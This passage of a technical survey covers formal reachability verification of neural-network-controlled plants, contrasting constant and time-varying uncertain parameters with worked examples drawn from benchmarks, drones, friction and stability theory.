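A plot of positions would not reveal this failure, because a car that turns right steadily at half the maximum rate ends at the same point, 3.7 metres to the side and 9.0 metres ahead, but with a heading of 45 degrees. The end positions for constant rates form a curve, and those for varying rates form a thin crescent around it. The curve meets the original line only at 10 metres ahead, but a car that turns right for 0.29 seconds and then left for 0.71 seconds ends on that line 9.5 metres ahead.

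After two seconds, the bounding boxes differ too. At a constant rate, the car can get at most 14.5 metres to the side, by turning at 67 degrees per second. At the full rate of 90 degrees per second, it has turned 180 degrees and is only 12.7 metres to the side. A car whose rate can vary can make a quarter turn in the first second and then drive straight, which takes it 6.4 + 10 = 16.4 metres to the side, 13 percent more than the constant-rate maximum. The distance ahead ranges from 0 to 20 metres in both cases.

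The worst signal here uses a turning rate of zero for half of the run, although zero is in the middle of the allowed range. Trying only the two extreme rates, with one switch between them, gives at most 15.9 metres. For the varying rate, Huang and colleagues chose a run that ends after one second, the last moment at which the two boxes still match.

### The cost of measuring a computed set

Comparing the two enclosures takes work even after both are computed. CORA took two hours to plot the polynomial zonotope for the varying rate. Huang and colleagues plotted this set more tightly in 1,063 seconds by calculating the outline of its convex hull and intersecting the hull with a plot made from only 20 splits.

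Another test measured the error of splitting on a plant with five states and time-varying parameters. The set had 96 symbols shared between its terms, so an exhaustive search for its largest extent in one direction would have to check 2⁹⁶ corners. An algorithm that finds groups of symbols that never multiply each other, and optimises each group separately, found the exact extent in each of six directions in about 15 seconds. With 10 splits, CORA's splitting method took a second or less and had errors of 0.4 to 1.0 percent. With 30 splits, it took between 227 and 5,818 seconds in five directions and exceeded the limit in the sixth, and the errors were still 0.3 to 0.8 percent.

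An error of 1 percent would hardly affect the 13 percent difference for the Dubins car after two seconds, but it could hide the difference in a well-damped loop, where the two models give nearly equal bounds.

### A vehicle platoon with its parameters held constant

The other plant Huang and colleagues tested is a nine-state platoon of four vehicles from a 2021 verification competition. The task is to prove that the vehicles keep a safe distance of 42 metres even if their communication fails. The leading vehicle's acceleration is an uncertain input, and the set of plant matrices covers the platoon both with and without communication.

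In the original benchmark, the parameters may vary over time. Huang and colleagues made them constant and compared their own method with the older zonotope method in CORA. Their method, with a time step of 0.036 seconds, took 9 seconds and gave a much tighter reachable set than the zonotope method, which took 15 seconds.

Holding the parameters constant makes the task easier by excluding a case that matters for safety. Communication works, is missing, or stays at a fixed level in between for the whole run, so a link never drops out partway through. A proof for the modified benchmark therefore does not establish that the original is safe.

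The older method's set also includes runs in which communication changes between steps, so some of the width that the new method removes may come from behaviour that can occur in the original benchmark. The experiment is good evidence that keeping track of constant parameters gives tighter sets on a plant of this size, but it does not show that the original benchmark allows such a tight set.

### What the neural benchmarks leave fixed

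Neither the car nor the platoon has a neural controller. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition in which four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, analysed 12 benchmarks with neural controllers. The competition's general plant equation, dx/dt = f(x, u), does not include an uncertain parameter.

Most of the uncertainty is in the start states. The physical constants have exact values: the single pendulum has a mass of 0.5 kg and no friction, the quadrotor has a mass of 1.4 kg, and the docking spacecraft has a mass of 12 kg. In the cruise control benchmark, the car in front brakes with one fixed command throughout the five-second run. A "verified" result for the pendulum therefore covers many start states, but only with those exact constants. It does not cover a mass that is 5 percent higher, whether for the whole run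 or only part of it.

The tools can handle only limited further uncertainty. For one of the double pendulum controllers, CORA's result was inconclusive. CROWN-Reach verified the controller in 67 seconds after dividing the initial set into 225 pieces, and JuliaReach took 14 minutes with 72 pieces. If an analyst split an uncertain mass into ten cells and ran JuliaReach on each, the proof would take more than two hours, assuming every cell was as hard as the original problem. The docking benchmark remains unsolved even with a fixed mass.

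The competition also shows that a modelling choice can change the verification result even when the plant and the network stay the same. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all verified the single pendulum with a control input that is held for 0.05 seconds at a time. immrax does not support held inputs, so it analysed a network that responds continuously. Under that model the pendulum violates its specification, and a simulation from one corner of the initial set confirms the violation. The results are consistent because the tools analysed different closed loops. Results can also differ in this way when two tools interpret an uncertain quantity differently.

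### The unicycle and its unexplained error

Only one benchmark, the unicycle, contains an explicit bounded error. It is a simple model of a car with position (x₁, x₂), heading x₃ and speed x₄:

x₁′ = x₄ cos x₃

x₂′ = x₄ sin x₃

x₃′ = u₂

x₄′ = u₁ + w

A network with 500 neurons sets the car's control inputs, u₁ and u₂, every 0.2 seconds. The car has to reach a small goal region within 10 seconds. The disturbance w lies between −0.0001 and 0.0001. Sasaki and colleagues call it a bounded error but do not specify whether it is constant.

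JuliaReach treats w as a constant with an uncertain initial value, which is state augmentation. The competition report does not explain how CORA and CROWN-Reach treat it. The *CORA tutorial* defines reachable sets so that an input can take any allowed value at each moment but a parameter stays fixed for the whole run. According to the CORA manual by Althoff and colleagues, a control loop with a neural network assigns the network's outputs to the plant's first inputs and treats any other inputs as uncertain. If the user lists w as a third input after u₁ and u₂, it can therefore vary over time, whereas state augmentation would keep it constant.

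All three tools verified the unicycle, in 8.0 seconds for CORA, 10.5 for CROWN-Reach and 7.1 for JuliaReach. JuliaReach's result covers only a constant w, which a table of the results wouldn't show. Someone who needs the guarantee for a varying w has to check the other tools' scripts, which the competition publishes, to see how they define w.

In this benchmark the choice probably matters very little. Take the coordinates in metres and ignore the network's reaction to w. Over 10 seconds, w can change the speed by at most 0.0001 × 10 = 0.001 metres per second and the distance travelled by

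½ × 0.0001 × 10² = 0.005 metres

or 5 millimetres. The bound is the same for a constant and a varying w, because a push that always acts in one direction does the most. For comparison, the speed at the start is uncertain by 0.005 metres per second in either direction, which adds up to 5 centimetres over the same time. In its narrower direction, the goal extends 20 centimetres to either side of its centre.

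A feedback controller that corrects its speed would reduce the 5 millimetres, and one that overcorrects could increase the effect of a varying w. But that effect would have to grow fortyfold to span the distance from the centre of the goal to its edge.

The proof has less margin than the size of the goal suggests, because in JuliaReach's simulations the car enters the goal only at the last moment. JuliaReach therefore divided the start set into 21 boxes and evaluated the result at exactly 10 seconds instead of over the last time interval. Even so, the unicycle is a poor test of the two models, because with an error this small, switching from one to the other hardly changes the enclosure.

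### A pilot who can change his mind

In the VerticalCAS benchmark, the uncertain quantity is the pilot's acceleration, which has a large effect and clearly can change. The benchmark models an aircraft whose collision avoidance system gives the pilot a new instruction every second. The system chooses among nine instructions, such as "do not descend", using one of nine networks depending on the previous instruction. The pilot may carry out most instructions with any of three accelerations. The specification requires the aircraft to stay more than 100 feet vertically from a second aircraft at each of the first 10 seconds, whatever accelerations the pilot chooses.

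This is a time-varying parameter in discrete time, since the pilot may choose a different acceleration each second. Some tools cannot handle all the choices efficiently, so the competition allows them to fix a rule instead. Under the "middle" rule, the pilot always takes the middle acceleration, and under the "worst" rule, the pilot takes the one that brings the aircraft closest together at that step. CORA and CROWN-Reach used both rules and agreed on every case, while JuliaReach used only the "middle" rule.

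A short calculation explains the verdicts. The aircraft starts between 129 and 133 feet above the other one and is descending. Sasaki and colleagues do not list the instructions that the networks gave. Suppose that from the first second they tell the pilot not to descend. He may then accelerate upwards at 8.05, 9.39 or 10.73 feet per second squared, a quarter to a third of gravity, until the descent ends. From the lowest starting height, the aircraft come this close:

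| Initial descent (ft/s) | Middle: verdict | Middle: closest distance | Worst: verdict | Worst: closest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Verified | 109 ft | Verified | 106 ft |
| 22.5 | Verified | 103 ft | Falsified | 98 ft |
| 25.5 | Falsified | 95 ft | Falsified | 89 ft |
| 28.5 | Falsified | 86 ft | Falsified | 79 ft |

The calculated distances match all eight verdicts. At an initial descent of 22.5 feet per second, the outcome depends on which acceleration the pilot chooses. The middle acceleration keeps the aircraft 103 feet apart, while the weakest brings them within 98 feet.

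Because the specification covers all of the pilot's choices, a single unsafe sequence of choices refutes it. The three faster descents are therefore unsafe. JuliaReach's results mark the 22.5 case as verified, but that verdict applies only to a pilot who always picks the middle value.

The slowest descent passed under both rules, but this does not settle whether it is safe when the pilot mixes accelerations. If the networks give the same instruction throughout the descent, no mixture is more dangerous than always taking the weakest acceleration, because pulling up harder at any step only increases the distance at later steps. The loop is then monotone in the pilot's choice, and the result for the weakest acceleration covers all sequences. But a different acceleration changes the height and climb rate, which may lead the networks to give a different instruction. The acceleration that looks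 worst at one step may then not be the worst over the whole run.

Checking every sequence seems feasible. With at most three choices in each of 10 steps, there are at most 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences for each initial descent rate. JuliaReach took 0.022 seconds for its one sequence at the slowest descent, so checking all the sequences for that rate would take about 22 minutes at the same speed. This count assumes that the networks give only one instruction at each step of a sequence, which CROWN-Reach checks in its analysis. If part of the height range led to another instruction, the tool would have to analyze both instructions.

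### One random draw per run or one per step

Analysts often simulate random runs before they attempt a proof. In the competition, CORA first simulates runs to look for violations and then confirms any violating run with reachability analysis, because ordinary simulation has rounding and integration errors. Whether the simulations can find a violation depends on how often they draw a new value for the uncertain quantity.

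Suppose an error w acts at each of 100 steps and its effects add up. Let s be the standard deviation of one draw of w. If the simulation draws w once and keeps it, the total is 100w, with a standard deviation of 100s. If it draws a new, independent value at each step, positive and negative errors mostly cancel. The variances add up to 100s², so the standard deviation of the total is only 10s.

The worst case is the same under both models. If w lies between −d and d, the largest total is 100d, which the varying model also allows because w may stay at d. But when values are drawn uniformly from that range, half of the simulations with one draw per run end more than 50d from zero. With one draw per step, the chance of ending that far out is less than one in 10¹⁷. Random tests would therefore make the system look much safer under the varying model than under the constant one, even though the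 varying model allows more disturbances.

The table compares this sum with two earlier loops, again with evenly distributed draws. The Dubins car simulation draws a new turning rate every 0.05 seconds.

| Quantity | Spread, one draw per run | Spread, one draw per step | Exact bound, constant | Exact bound, varying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of 100 errors | 58d | 5.8d | 100d | 100d |
| Dubins car, sideways after 2 s | 11.4 m | 3.2 m | 14.5 m | 16.4 m |
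| Overcorrecting loop, long run | 0.32d | 0.96d | 0.56d | 5d |

For the car, random tests usually produce larger sideways displacements with a constant rate than with a varying one, but the exact bounds are wider for the varying rate. Half of the runs with a constant rate end at least 12.7 metres to the side. When the rate changes at random every 0.05 seconds, the car mostly weaves around its original line and rarely gets that far, although a suitable sequence of rates could take it to 16.4 metres.

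In the overcorrecting loop, drawing a new value at each step produces a wider spread than keeping one value constant, because the loop suppresses a constant error. The new draws still give little idea of the worst case, because the chance that the state is beyond 4d at any given step is less than one in a million.

Drawing only the extreme values −d and d helps in this loop. Of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten such values, the two that alternate at every step push the state to 4.46d, so a few thousand simulations will probably include one of them. Drawing only extremes does not help with the sum of 100 errors, where only two of the 2¹⁰⁰ sequences reach 100d. It also helps little with the oscillator whose stiffness switches, where timing also matters.

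The CORA manual describes settings for how many constant pieces the random input signal has and what share of its values comes from the corners of the allowed set. With one piece, every simulated run has a constant input, even if the reachability analysis lets it vary. The manual's own example uses ten pieces over five seconds and takes all input values from the corners. The basic simulation command accepts a changing signal for an input but only one value for a parameter, so the user has to model a varying parameter as an input to simulate it.

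CORA can also use rapidly exploring random trees, which extend earlier runs towards parts of the state space not yet covered. These trees suit a varying parameter better than independent runs do, because each extension starts from a state that earlier choices have already pushed outwards.

The number of changes also matters for inner approximations. For nonlinear plants, one of CORA's inner-approximation algorithms replaces a varying input with a signal that changes a fixed number of times, zero by default. With that default, the resulting set lies inside the reachable set for a varying input but covers only runs in which the input stays constant. If it is much smaller than the enclosure, recomputing it with some changes allowed can help show whether the difference comes from holding the input constant or from a loose enclosure.

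## When only the time-varying model is sound

Many quantities change during a run, including some that look like constants in the equations. A proof that holds for every constant value does not cover quantities that change, so a valid guarantee needs an analysis that lets the parameter vary during the run.

### Quantities that change during the run

A drone's thrust depends on its battery voltage. *L1Quad* (2023), a study of quadrotor control under disturbances, reports that a lithium polymer cell supplies 4.2 volts when full and 3.2 volts when nearly empty. At the same motor command, thrust falls with the square of the voltage, so a drone with a nearly empty battery produces 42 percent less thrust than one with a full battery. In *Accurate Control under Voltage Drop for Rotor Drones* (2025), Liu, Jia and colleagues flew a drone for more than 280 seconds with a controller that did not correct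 for the voltage drop, and the drone gradually sank.

Battery voltage drops whenever the motors work hard, so it can vary even within the ten seconds that a reachability run often covers, when the battery hardly discharges. *Battery-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Aggressive Quadrotor Flight* (Sánchez Roncero, Andersson and Ögren, 2026) fits a battery model to a 38-gram quadrotor flown by a neural network. With its coefficients, ten seconds at full motor command discharge the battery by only 0.03 volts, but the load lowers the voltage of a full battery by about 0.6 volts, three quarters of it within half a second. The voltage recovers when the motors slow down, so the thrust per unit of command rises and falls with every hard manoeuvre. The onboard controller compensates by raising the command, but it uses a filtered voltage that lags by about 0.2 seconds, and it cannot raise a command that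 is already at its limit.

Temperature acts more slowly. *Lubricant Temperature Observer for Gearboxes in Industrial Robots* (Bauer, Neher and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 50 °C difference changes a robot joint's friction parameters by 40 to 60 percent. In one test, the grease in a large gearbox took at least 13 minutes to warm from 40 to 50 °C. If friction changes in proportion to temperature, the parameters change by less than 1 percent per minute at that rate, but by 24 to 36 percent as the joint warms from 20 to 50 °C. A constant friction parameter is therefore a good approximation during a one-minute movement, but a poor one over a morning of work.

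Loads also change, as when a rocket burns fuel or a delivery drone picks up a package. In one test of *L1Quad*, a person hung a 300-gram weight under one motor of a hovering 0.63 kg quadrotor. Without the adaptive part of its controller, the quadrotor crashed. A load can also shift without changing the total mass. In another test, the quadrotor flew circles at 2.5 metres per second, tilting by up to 45 degrees, while carrying a half-full bottle that added about 50 percent to its weight. The sloshing liquid constantly changed the vehicle's centre of mass and moment of inertia.

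### Fixed in the world but changing along the path

Some quantities stay constant at each place, but a machine meets different values as it moves. Suppose a neural network controller accelerates a car as hard as the tyres allow for the first 10 metres, then brakes as hard as they allow. If the friction coefficient is the same everywhere, the car brakes as hard as it accelerated and stops at 20 metres, whether the road is dry or icy. It therefore stops before reaching an obstacle at 25 metres for every constant coefficient.

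Now suppose that the first 10 metres are dry, with a friction coefficient of 0.8, and the rest is icy, with a coefficient of 0.2. The car needs four times as much distance to brake as it did to accelerate. It would stop at 50 metres, but it hits the obstacle first, at about 36 kilometres per hour, although the road has not changed.

An analyst who had a map of the ice could write the coefficient as a function of position. The time-varying model doesn't require a map because it covers every possible arrangement of patches.

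Drones can also fly through patches of disturbed air. In the *L1Quad* tests, one path led over a gym mat whose surface was only 5 centimetres below the intended flight height. For about three seconds, air reflected from the mat pushed the quadrotor upwards. Another path passed beneath a heavier, hovering quadrotor, whose downwash pushed the test vehicle about 0.3 metres off its intended height when adaptive control was off. The mat and the hovering quadrotor stayed roughly in place, but each exerted a force on the test vehicle only while it was nearby.

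### Omitted functions of the state

A parameter may also stand in for a relationship that the analyst left out of the model, as is common with friction. Bauer and colleagues describe gearbox friction as having three parts: dry friction, an extra resistance that fades as the joint starts to move, and viscous friction that grows with speed. Many plant models replace all three with a single coefficient c that multiplies the speed.

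Suppose a freely spinning joint with an inertia of 0.1 kg m² has 1 newton metre of dry friction, plus 0.02 newton metres for every radian per second of speed. At 100 radians per second, the total friction is 3 newton metres, so c is 0.03. When the joint has slowed to 10 radians per second, the total is 1.2 newton metres and c has quadrupled to 0.12.

No constant c reproduces this run. The joint slows from 100 to 10 radians per second in 4.58 seconds and turns through 221 radians. The only constant c that gives the correct final speed at that time is 0.050, but with that value the joint turns through only 179 radians. The joint's actual state is therefore outside the constant-parameter set, even though c stays within its interval throughout the run.

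Friction can also depend on position. *Interpretable Robotic Friction Learning via Symbolic Regression* (2025) reports measurements on two joints of an industrial robot over their full ranges of speed and position. These joints were chosen because their friction varies more than that of the other joints, as the torque from gravity changes with the arm's configuration.

It is often best to add the missing function to the plant model. The dry and viscous friction coefficients may then be constant over a short run, and the analyst can treat them that way. If the function is unknown, a time-varying c covers it. Althoff and colleagues used a time-varying parameter in this way for their truck, whose controller gains depend on its speed.

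Control theorists long hoped that checking constant values would be enough to prove stability. *The birth of the global stability theory* (2021) recounts that Mark Aizerman asked whether a feedback loop with one nonlinear element is stable whenever it is stable for every constant gain in that element's range. Krasovsky found a counterexample with two state variables, in which some runs go to infinity. In 1957 Rudolf Kalman proposed a version with a stricter condition. As *Differential analysis of nonlinear systems* (2014) states it, his conjecture was that the nonlinear loop is stable if the element's slope always lies between a and b and the loop is stable for every constant gain between a and b.

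That version is false too. *The Yakubovich S-Lemma Revisited* (2022) notes that neither conjecture holds in general for systems with three or more states. *Construction of Periodic Counterexamples to the Discrete-Time Kalman Conjecture* (2020) gives a systematic way to build nonlinear elements that violate Kalman's conjecture in discrete time. Checking constant gains is still enough for some special classes, such as loops with a monotone sign pattern, in which no state pushes another down.

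These results matter for the controller as well as the plant. A neural network's slope differs from state to state, so replacing the network with an unknown constant gain doesn't give a sound proof either.

### A loop that is stable for every constant gain and still chaotic

Citro, Petrillo and Sornette (2026), in *Chaos without Local Spectral Instability in a Kicked Oscillator*, measured how far the constant and time-varying models can be from the truth. Their damped oscillator receives a kick at regular intervals, and the strength of the kick depends on the oscillator's position. With a suitable scale, the position y at successive kicks follows

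y(n+1) = 1.7076 sin y(n) − 0.9 y(n−1) + 1.885

The difference e between any two runs then obeys

e(n+1) = t(n)·e(n) − 0.9 e(n−1)

where the gain t(n) depends on the positions in both runs and lies between −1.7076 and 1.7076. If t were constant, every difference would shrink by about 5 percent per step on average. An analyst who models t as an unknown constant would conclude that all runs settle at the same point.

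Citro and colleagues give a computer-assisted proof that the loop contains chaotic motion. In their simulations, 37 percent of the sampled start states led to this motion, during which small differences in state grow by about 11 percent per step.

The cause is the order of the gains. When t changes sign at the right moments, the two terms on the right-hand side add up where they would otherwise partly cancel. To confirm this, Citro and colleagues recorded 200,000 steps of the chaotic run, sorted them by gain, and computed the growth again. In the sorted order, differences shrank by 5 percent per step, just as they do for a constant gain.

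The time-varying model is sound here but very conservative. It lets t alternate between its two extremes, which multiplies differences by 2.13 per step, when the real factor is 1.11. It is also conservative when the kicks are weaker. Once the largest gain exceeds 0.1, a freely varying t can make differences grow, so convergence can't be proved under that model. In simulations, Citro and colleagues found no lasting motion other than the resting point until the largest gain reached about 0.36.

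### Approximation errors

The analyst's simplifications can also create a varying parameter. Huang and colleagues extend their method for linear plants to nonlinear ones by linearising the plant in each time step. The matrix of the resulting linear equation may be any of the derivative matrices that occur in the current reachable set. The matrix that describes the true motion depends on the state, so it changes as the state moves. They therefore have to use Algorithm 2, for time-varying parameters, even if every physical constant of the plant is known exactly.

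The set of matrices and the reachable set depend on each other, so Huang and colleagues start with a guess for the reachable set, derive the matrices from it and compute the resulting set. If the result lies inside the guess, it is a valid enclosure. Otherwise, they enlarge the result and use it as the next guess. Restarting the constant-parameter algorithm at every time step would not be valid, because the derivatives also change within a step.

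Treating a varying parameter as an unknown constant can exclude the true state. Suppose a weight on a rigid 1-metre rod starts from rest in the horizontal position. Its equation of motion contains sin θ, where θ is the angle from the downward vertical. An analyst can write sin θ as cθ, where c rises from 0.64 in the horizontal position to 1 at the bottom. The weight reaches the bottom after 0.592 seconds, moving at 4.43 metres per second. The only constant c in that range that brings it there at that time is 0.718, which gives a speed of 4.17 metres per second. The constant-parameter set at 0.592 seconds therefore doesn't contain the pendulum's actual state.

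Huang and colleagues also use Algorithm 2 for linear plants whose matrix A(t) is a known function of time. In each step, the algorithm replaces this known matrix with the set of values it takes during that step, and the true matrix moves through this set.

A constant parameter can produce a time-varying error when the analyst models its effect as an added disturbance. *L1Quad* expresses a wrong mass as an added force, much like the added disturbance for the cart of uncertain mass. If the cart's true mass is 0.9 kg, the acceleration error changes from 1.11 to −1.11 metres per second squared when the network switches from pushing with 10 newtons to braking with 10, although the mass stays the same. The analyst can therefore model the mass as constant, but not the added disturbance. JuliaReach's constant w in the unicycle benchmark would not cover such an error.

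### Quantities that really are constant

Some parameters are constant or nearly so, and an analyst need not treat them as varying. A payload has the same mass from one pickup to the next, and a badly calibrated amplifier can have the same wrong gain all day. The length of a robot's link changes a little with temperature, but Bauer and colleagues cite a measured error of only 0.441 millimetres at the tool of a standard industrial robot, including all thermal effects. Similarly, the quadrotor simulator of Sánchez Roncero and colleagues recomputes the battery voltage throughout a flight but treats mass as a plain parameter with 5 percent uncertainty.

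Letting such quantities vary can lead an analyst to reject a safe controller. The lightly damped cart, for instance, settles at its target if the amplifier's gain is wrong by a constant 20 percent, but it may not settle if the gain switches by that much. The time-varying analysis therefore can't prove that the cart settles, and an engineer who trusts it might weaken the controller or add damping to fix a problem that the amplifier can't cause.

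If a quantity changes only at known events, the analyst can combine the two models. For a robot that picks up one package, the mass has one constant value before the pickup and another afterwards. The analyst computes the reachable set up to the pickup with a constant mass, then discards the old mass and continues from every state reachable at the pickup with the new mass range. This is much less conservative than allowing a change at every step. In the overcorrecting loop, a disturbance that changes once can move the state at most 1.8d from zero, while one that can change at every step can move it almost 5d.

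### When the equation itself assumes a constant

The time-varying model is sound only if its equation holds while the parameter changes. Textbook equations often assume a constant parameter, and their derivations may rely on this assumption implicitly.

A spinning body is the standard example. Let I be its moment of inertia, ω its speed of rotation and τ the torque on it. For a constant I, the equation is dω/dt = τ/I, and an analyst may be tempted to let I range over an interval. But the underlying law concerns angular momentum:

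d(Iω)/dt = τ

If I changes, the product rule gives

I·dω/dt = τ − (dI/dt)·ω

The textbook equation dω/dt = τ/I omits the effect of changing inertia. If a satellite pulls in its booms with no torque acting on it, and its inertia falls from 1 to 0.8 kg m², its angular momentum stays the same and its rotational speed rises by 25 percent. But with τ = 0, the equation gives dω/dt = 0 for any I, even if I varies freely between 0.8 and 1 kg m². The computed set therefore contains only the original speed and excludes the satellite's actual speed.

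The extra term contains dI/dt, so adding it to the equation requires a bound on how fast the inertia can change. Using the angular momentum L = Iω as the state is simpler. Then dL/dt = τ holds even if the inertia jumps, and the speed that the network receives is L/I. If the initial speed is ω₀ and the inertia always lies between 0.8 and 1, the speed without torque can range from 0.8ω₀ to 1.25ω₀.

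The right equation also depends on why the inertia changes. Suppose the satellite releases the tips of its booms instead of pulling the booms in, which again reduces its inertia from 1 to 0.8. The tips carry away their own angular momentum, so the release doesn't change the satellite's turning speed, and dω/dt = τ/I is correct. The interval for I is the same in both cases, so the analyst can't choose the equation from the interval alone. Electrical models have the same problem, since the current into a capacitor is C·dV/dt only if the capacitance C is constant, and otherwise it is d(CV)/dt.

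The proof for *L1Quad* assumes a constant inertia matrix. To cover a sloshing load, an analyst has to include every effect of the changing inertia in the unknown moment that the paper adds to the equation of rotation. The proof then applies if that moment is bounded and doesn't change too abruptly. The second condition requires the disturbance to be continuous in time, so the theorem doesn't cover the instant when a weight is suddenly attached. The successful flights with weights attached in mid-hover are still good experimental evidence for the controller.

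### Changes between updates and values outside the interval

A model in which the parameter changes only when the network updates can still miss real behaviour. The network of Sánchez Roncero and colleagues issues a command every 20 milliseconds. An onboard controller adjusts the motors every 2 milliseconds to follow it, so the load on the battery can change ten times before the next command. Part of the voltage responds with a time constant of only 20 milliseconds. If all four motors go from half to full command, the fitted model produces an immediate extra dip of about 0.4 volts, which fades over roughly 0.3 seconds.

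Shen and Chou treat the held command as a state with a derivative of zero, which is correct because the computer holds it constant between updates. Doing the same for the quadrotor's thrust would be wrong because thrust also depends on the voltage. A sound model has to let the voltage vary continuously between updates or compute it from the load.

Allowing any kind of variation also does not help if the interval is too narrow. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues start their training runs with batteries between 3.45 and 4.20 volts, measured at rest. In their model, a battery at 3.45 volts drops to about 2.9 volts when all motors run at full command. An analyst who uses the resting voltages as the interval for a flight therefore leaves out the lowest voltages, which matter most for a hard turn.

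Averages cause a similar error. To isolate the effect of speed, *Interpretable Robotic Friction Learning via Symbolic Regression* averages the measured friction at each constant speed. The resulting curve is useful for modelling, but friction at individual joint positions can be higher or lower, so an interval for a safety proof has to come from the lowest and highest values.

Damage can take a parameter outside any interval measured on an undamaged machine. In the *L1Quad* tests, cutting a quarter off one propeller made the quadrotor crash while flying a slow circle with the adaptive control off. A proof that assumes intact propellers does not apply to that flight under either model.

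### A test for each uncertain quantity

An analyst can choose a model by asking three questions about each quantity:

1. **What could change it?** Possible causes are time, heat, wear, a change of place, the machine's own motion, its commands, and any approximation in the model. If none of these can act during the run, the constant-parameter model is sound.
2. **How much could it change within the time horizon?** The answer has to include changes between network updates and the most extreme values, not just typical ones. If the possible change is small, the analyst can split the quantity into an unknown constant and a small varying part. In the overcorrecting loop, a varying part of at most 1 percent of d enlarges the long-run bound only slightly. A limit on the rate of change can help in a similar way.
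3. **Does the equation still hold while it changes?** To check, the analyst writes p(t) in place of p and repeats the derivation from the underlying law. If p is inside a derivative, as I is in d(Iω)/dt, the equation needs an extra term or a different state variable.

Nothing joins or leaves the 38-gram quadrotor during a ten-second indoor flight, so its mass is constant and the analyst can use one symbol for it throughout. The voltage changes with the load, by more than half a volt and partly within a control period, so it can't be a constant parameter. The rotor equation still holds when the voltage changes, because it uses the voltage at each moment and tracks the rotors' delayed response separately.

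The analyst can therefore let the voltage vary freely over an interval that includes its values under load. A tighter option is to add the fitted battery model to the plant. The model's coefficients can be constant, but its prediction error changes during the flight and needs a time-varying term. On flights that Sánchez Roncero and colleagues had not used for fitting, the error under high load was below 84 millivolts for 95 percent of the time. A safety proof needs a bound that also covers the other 5 percent.

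## Slowly drifting parameters and guarantees without a time limit

Grease warms and batteries discharge slowly, so modeling their effects with constant parameters is wrong over a long run. Letting these parameters jump across their whole ranges at every step is far too pessimistic. Limiting how fast they can change gives a model between these two extremes.

### A limit on the rate of change

The analyst keeps p as an extra state, as in state augmentation, but replaces dp/dt = 0 with

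dp/dt = q, where |q| ≤ r

Here q may vary freely, and p must stay in P. With r = 0, this is the constant-parameter model. As r grows, p can follow faster signals, and the reachable set approaches that of the time-varying model. The two sets never quite match in continuous time, because a jump in p would need an infinite rate.

In discrete time, the rate limit is |p(k+1) − p(k)| ≤ r, and the rate-limited model coincides with the arbitrarily varying one once r equals the width of P. *Affine Parameter-Dependent Lyapunov Functions for LPV Systems with Affine Dependence* (Cox, Weiland and Tóth, 2018) simplifies a stability test by treating the next parameter value as independent of the current one. This leaves fewer conditions to check but makes the test more conservative for a slowly varying parameter.

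The overcorrecting loop x(k+1) = −0.8x(k) + w(k) shows the transition. Let w stay between −d and d and change by at most rd per step. The worst signal alternates between d and d − rd. Its average moves the state to (1 − r/2)d/1.8 in the long run, and the alternating part, of size rd/2, adds five times its own size. The sum is

(1 + 4r)d/1.8

This gives 0.56d for a constant disturbance (r = 0) and 5d for an arbitrary one (r = 2). A change of 1 percent of d per step gives 0.58d, and a change of 10 percent gives 0.78d.

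To keep p inside P, the model must allow only downward changes at the upper end of P and only upward changes at the lower end. *Stability analysis of LPV systems with piecewise differentiable parameters* builds this rule into its equations. If a tool omits the rule, the interval for p widens by r on each side every second. The enclosure remains valid, but over a long run it can become larger than the enclosure for the time-varying model. Cutting the set back to P after each step prevents this growth, although a zonotope can't represent the resulting set exactly.

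### How far a drifting run can depart from a constant one

An analyst who has already computed the constant-parameter set can sometimes widen it to cover slow drift. Compare a drifting run with a run from the same start in which p keeps its initial value, and let D be the distance between their states. After t seconds, the two parameter values differ by at most rt. Let M bound how much a unit change in p alters the state's rate of change along the constant run, and let L bound the rate at which the loop can drive two states apart. Then

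dD/dt ≤ L·D + M·r·t

Since D starts at zero, Grönwall's inequality, which bounds any quantity that grows at most this fast, gives after T seconds

D(T) ≤ M·r·(exp(LT) − 1 − LT)/L²

When L is close to zero, the bound is approximately MrT²/2.

Take the lightly damped cart with an uncertain actuator gain,

x″ = −g·x − 0.1x′

and let g lie between 0.8 and 1.2, a range in which fast switching can make the swings grow. The cart starts at rest 1 metre from its target, and g changes by at most 0.001 per second. With a constant gain the cart never gets farther away than 1 metre, so M = 1. In the plane of position and velocity, distances grow by at most 6.2 percent per second, so L = 0.062. Over ten seconds the bound is

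D(10) ≤ 0.001 × 62 = 0.062 metres

Widening the constant-parameter set by 6.2 centimetres therefore covers every drifting run. Comparing each drifting run with one in which g is held at its halfway value, at five seconds, reduces the margin to 3.5 centimetres. The actual effect is smaller still, as a gain that rises from 1 at the full rate changes the final position by about 1 centimetre.

The bound depends heavily on the choice of L. Textbooks usually use a Lipschitz constant for L, which limits how much the rates of change at two states can differ. Here that constant is 1.21 per second, which makes the bound for ten seconds 126 metres. The Lipschitz constant counts the state's circling around the target as growth, although circling doesn't move two states farther apart.

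Even with the better value of L, the bound is too loose to be useful over longer runs. After one minute it is about 9 metres, while the real cart is within roughly 5 centimetres of its target.

### A constant plus a small remainder

If a tool doesn't support a bound r on the parameter's rate of change, the analyst can write p(t) = c + q(t), where c is an unknown constant and q varies freely within ±ε. The tool then uses one symbol for c throughout the run and a new symbol for q at every step. In a run of length T, the parameter stays within rT/2 of its value at time T/2, so ε = rT/2 is large enough.

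For the overcorrecting loop, the long-run bound is (d − ε)/1.8 + 5ε. If w changes by at most 0.1 percent of d per step, it drifts by at most 0.1d over 100 steps, so ε is 0.05d and the bound is 0.78d. The exact bound with the rate limit is 0.56d. The split gives a looser bound because it allows the remainder to jump back and forth at every step, but 0.78d is still much tighter than 5d. The split also suits quantities with a small, fast ripple, such as a calibrated gain with electrical noise, for which a rate limit would be useless.

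### Parameters that jump only rarely

A robot's mass jumps when it picks up or puts down a package, so no rate bound fits, but the number of jumps is limited. *Stability analysis of LPV systems with piecewise differentiable parameters* models this by adding a clock to the state. Between jumps, the parameter drifts within a rate bound while the clock runs. At a jump, the parameter takes any new value in P and the clock returns to zero. The parameter can jump again only after the clock reaches a minimum time, called the dwell time.

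In the overcorrecting loop, allowing the disturbance to jump at most once every five steps lowers the bound from 5d to 1.88d, because two thirds of the effect of one reversal has decayed before the next can occur.

### Sets that no run leaves

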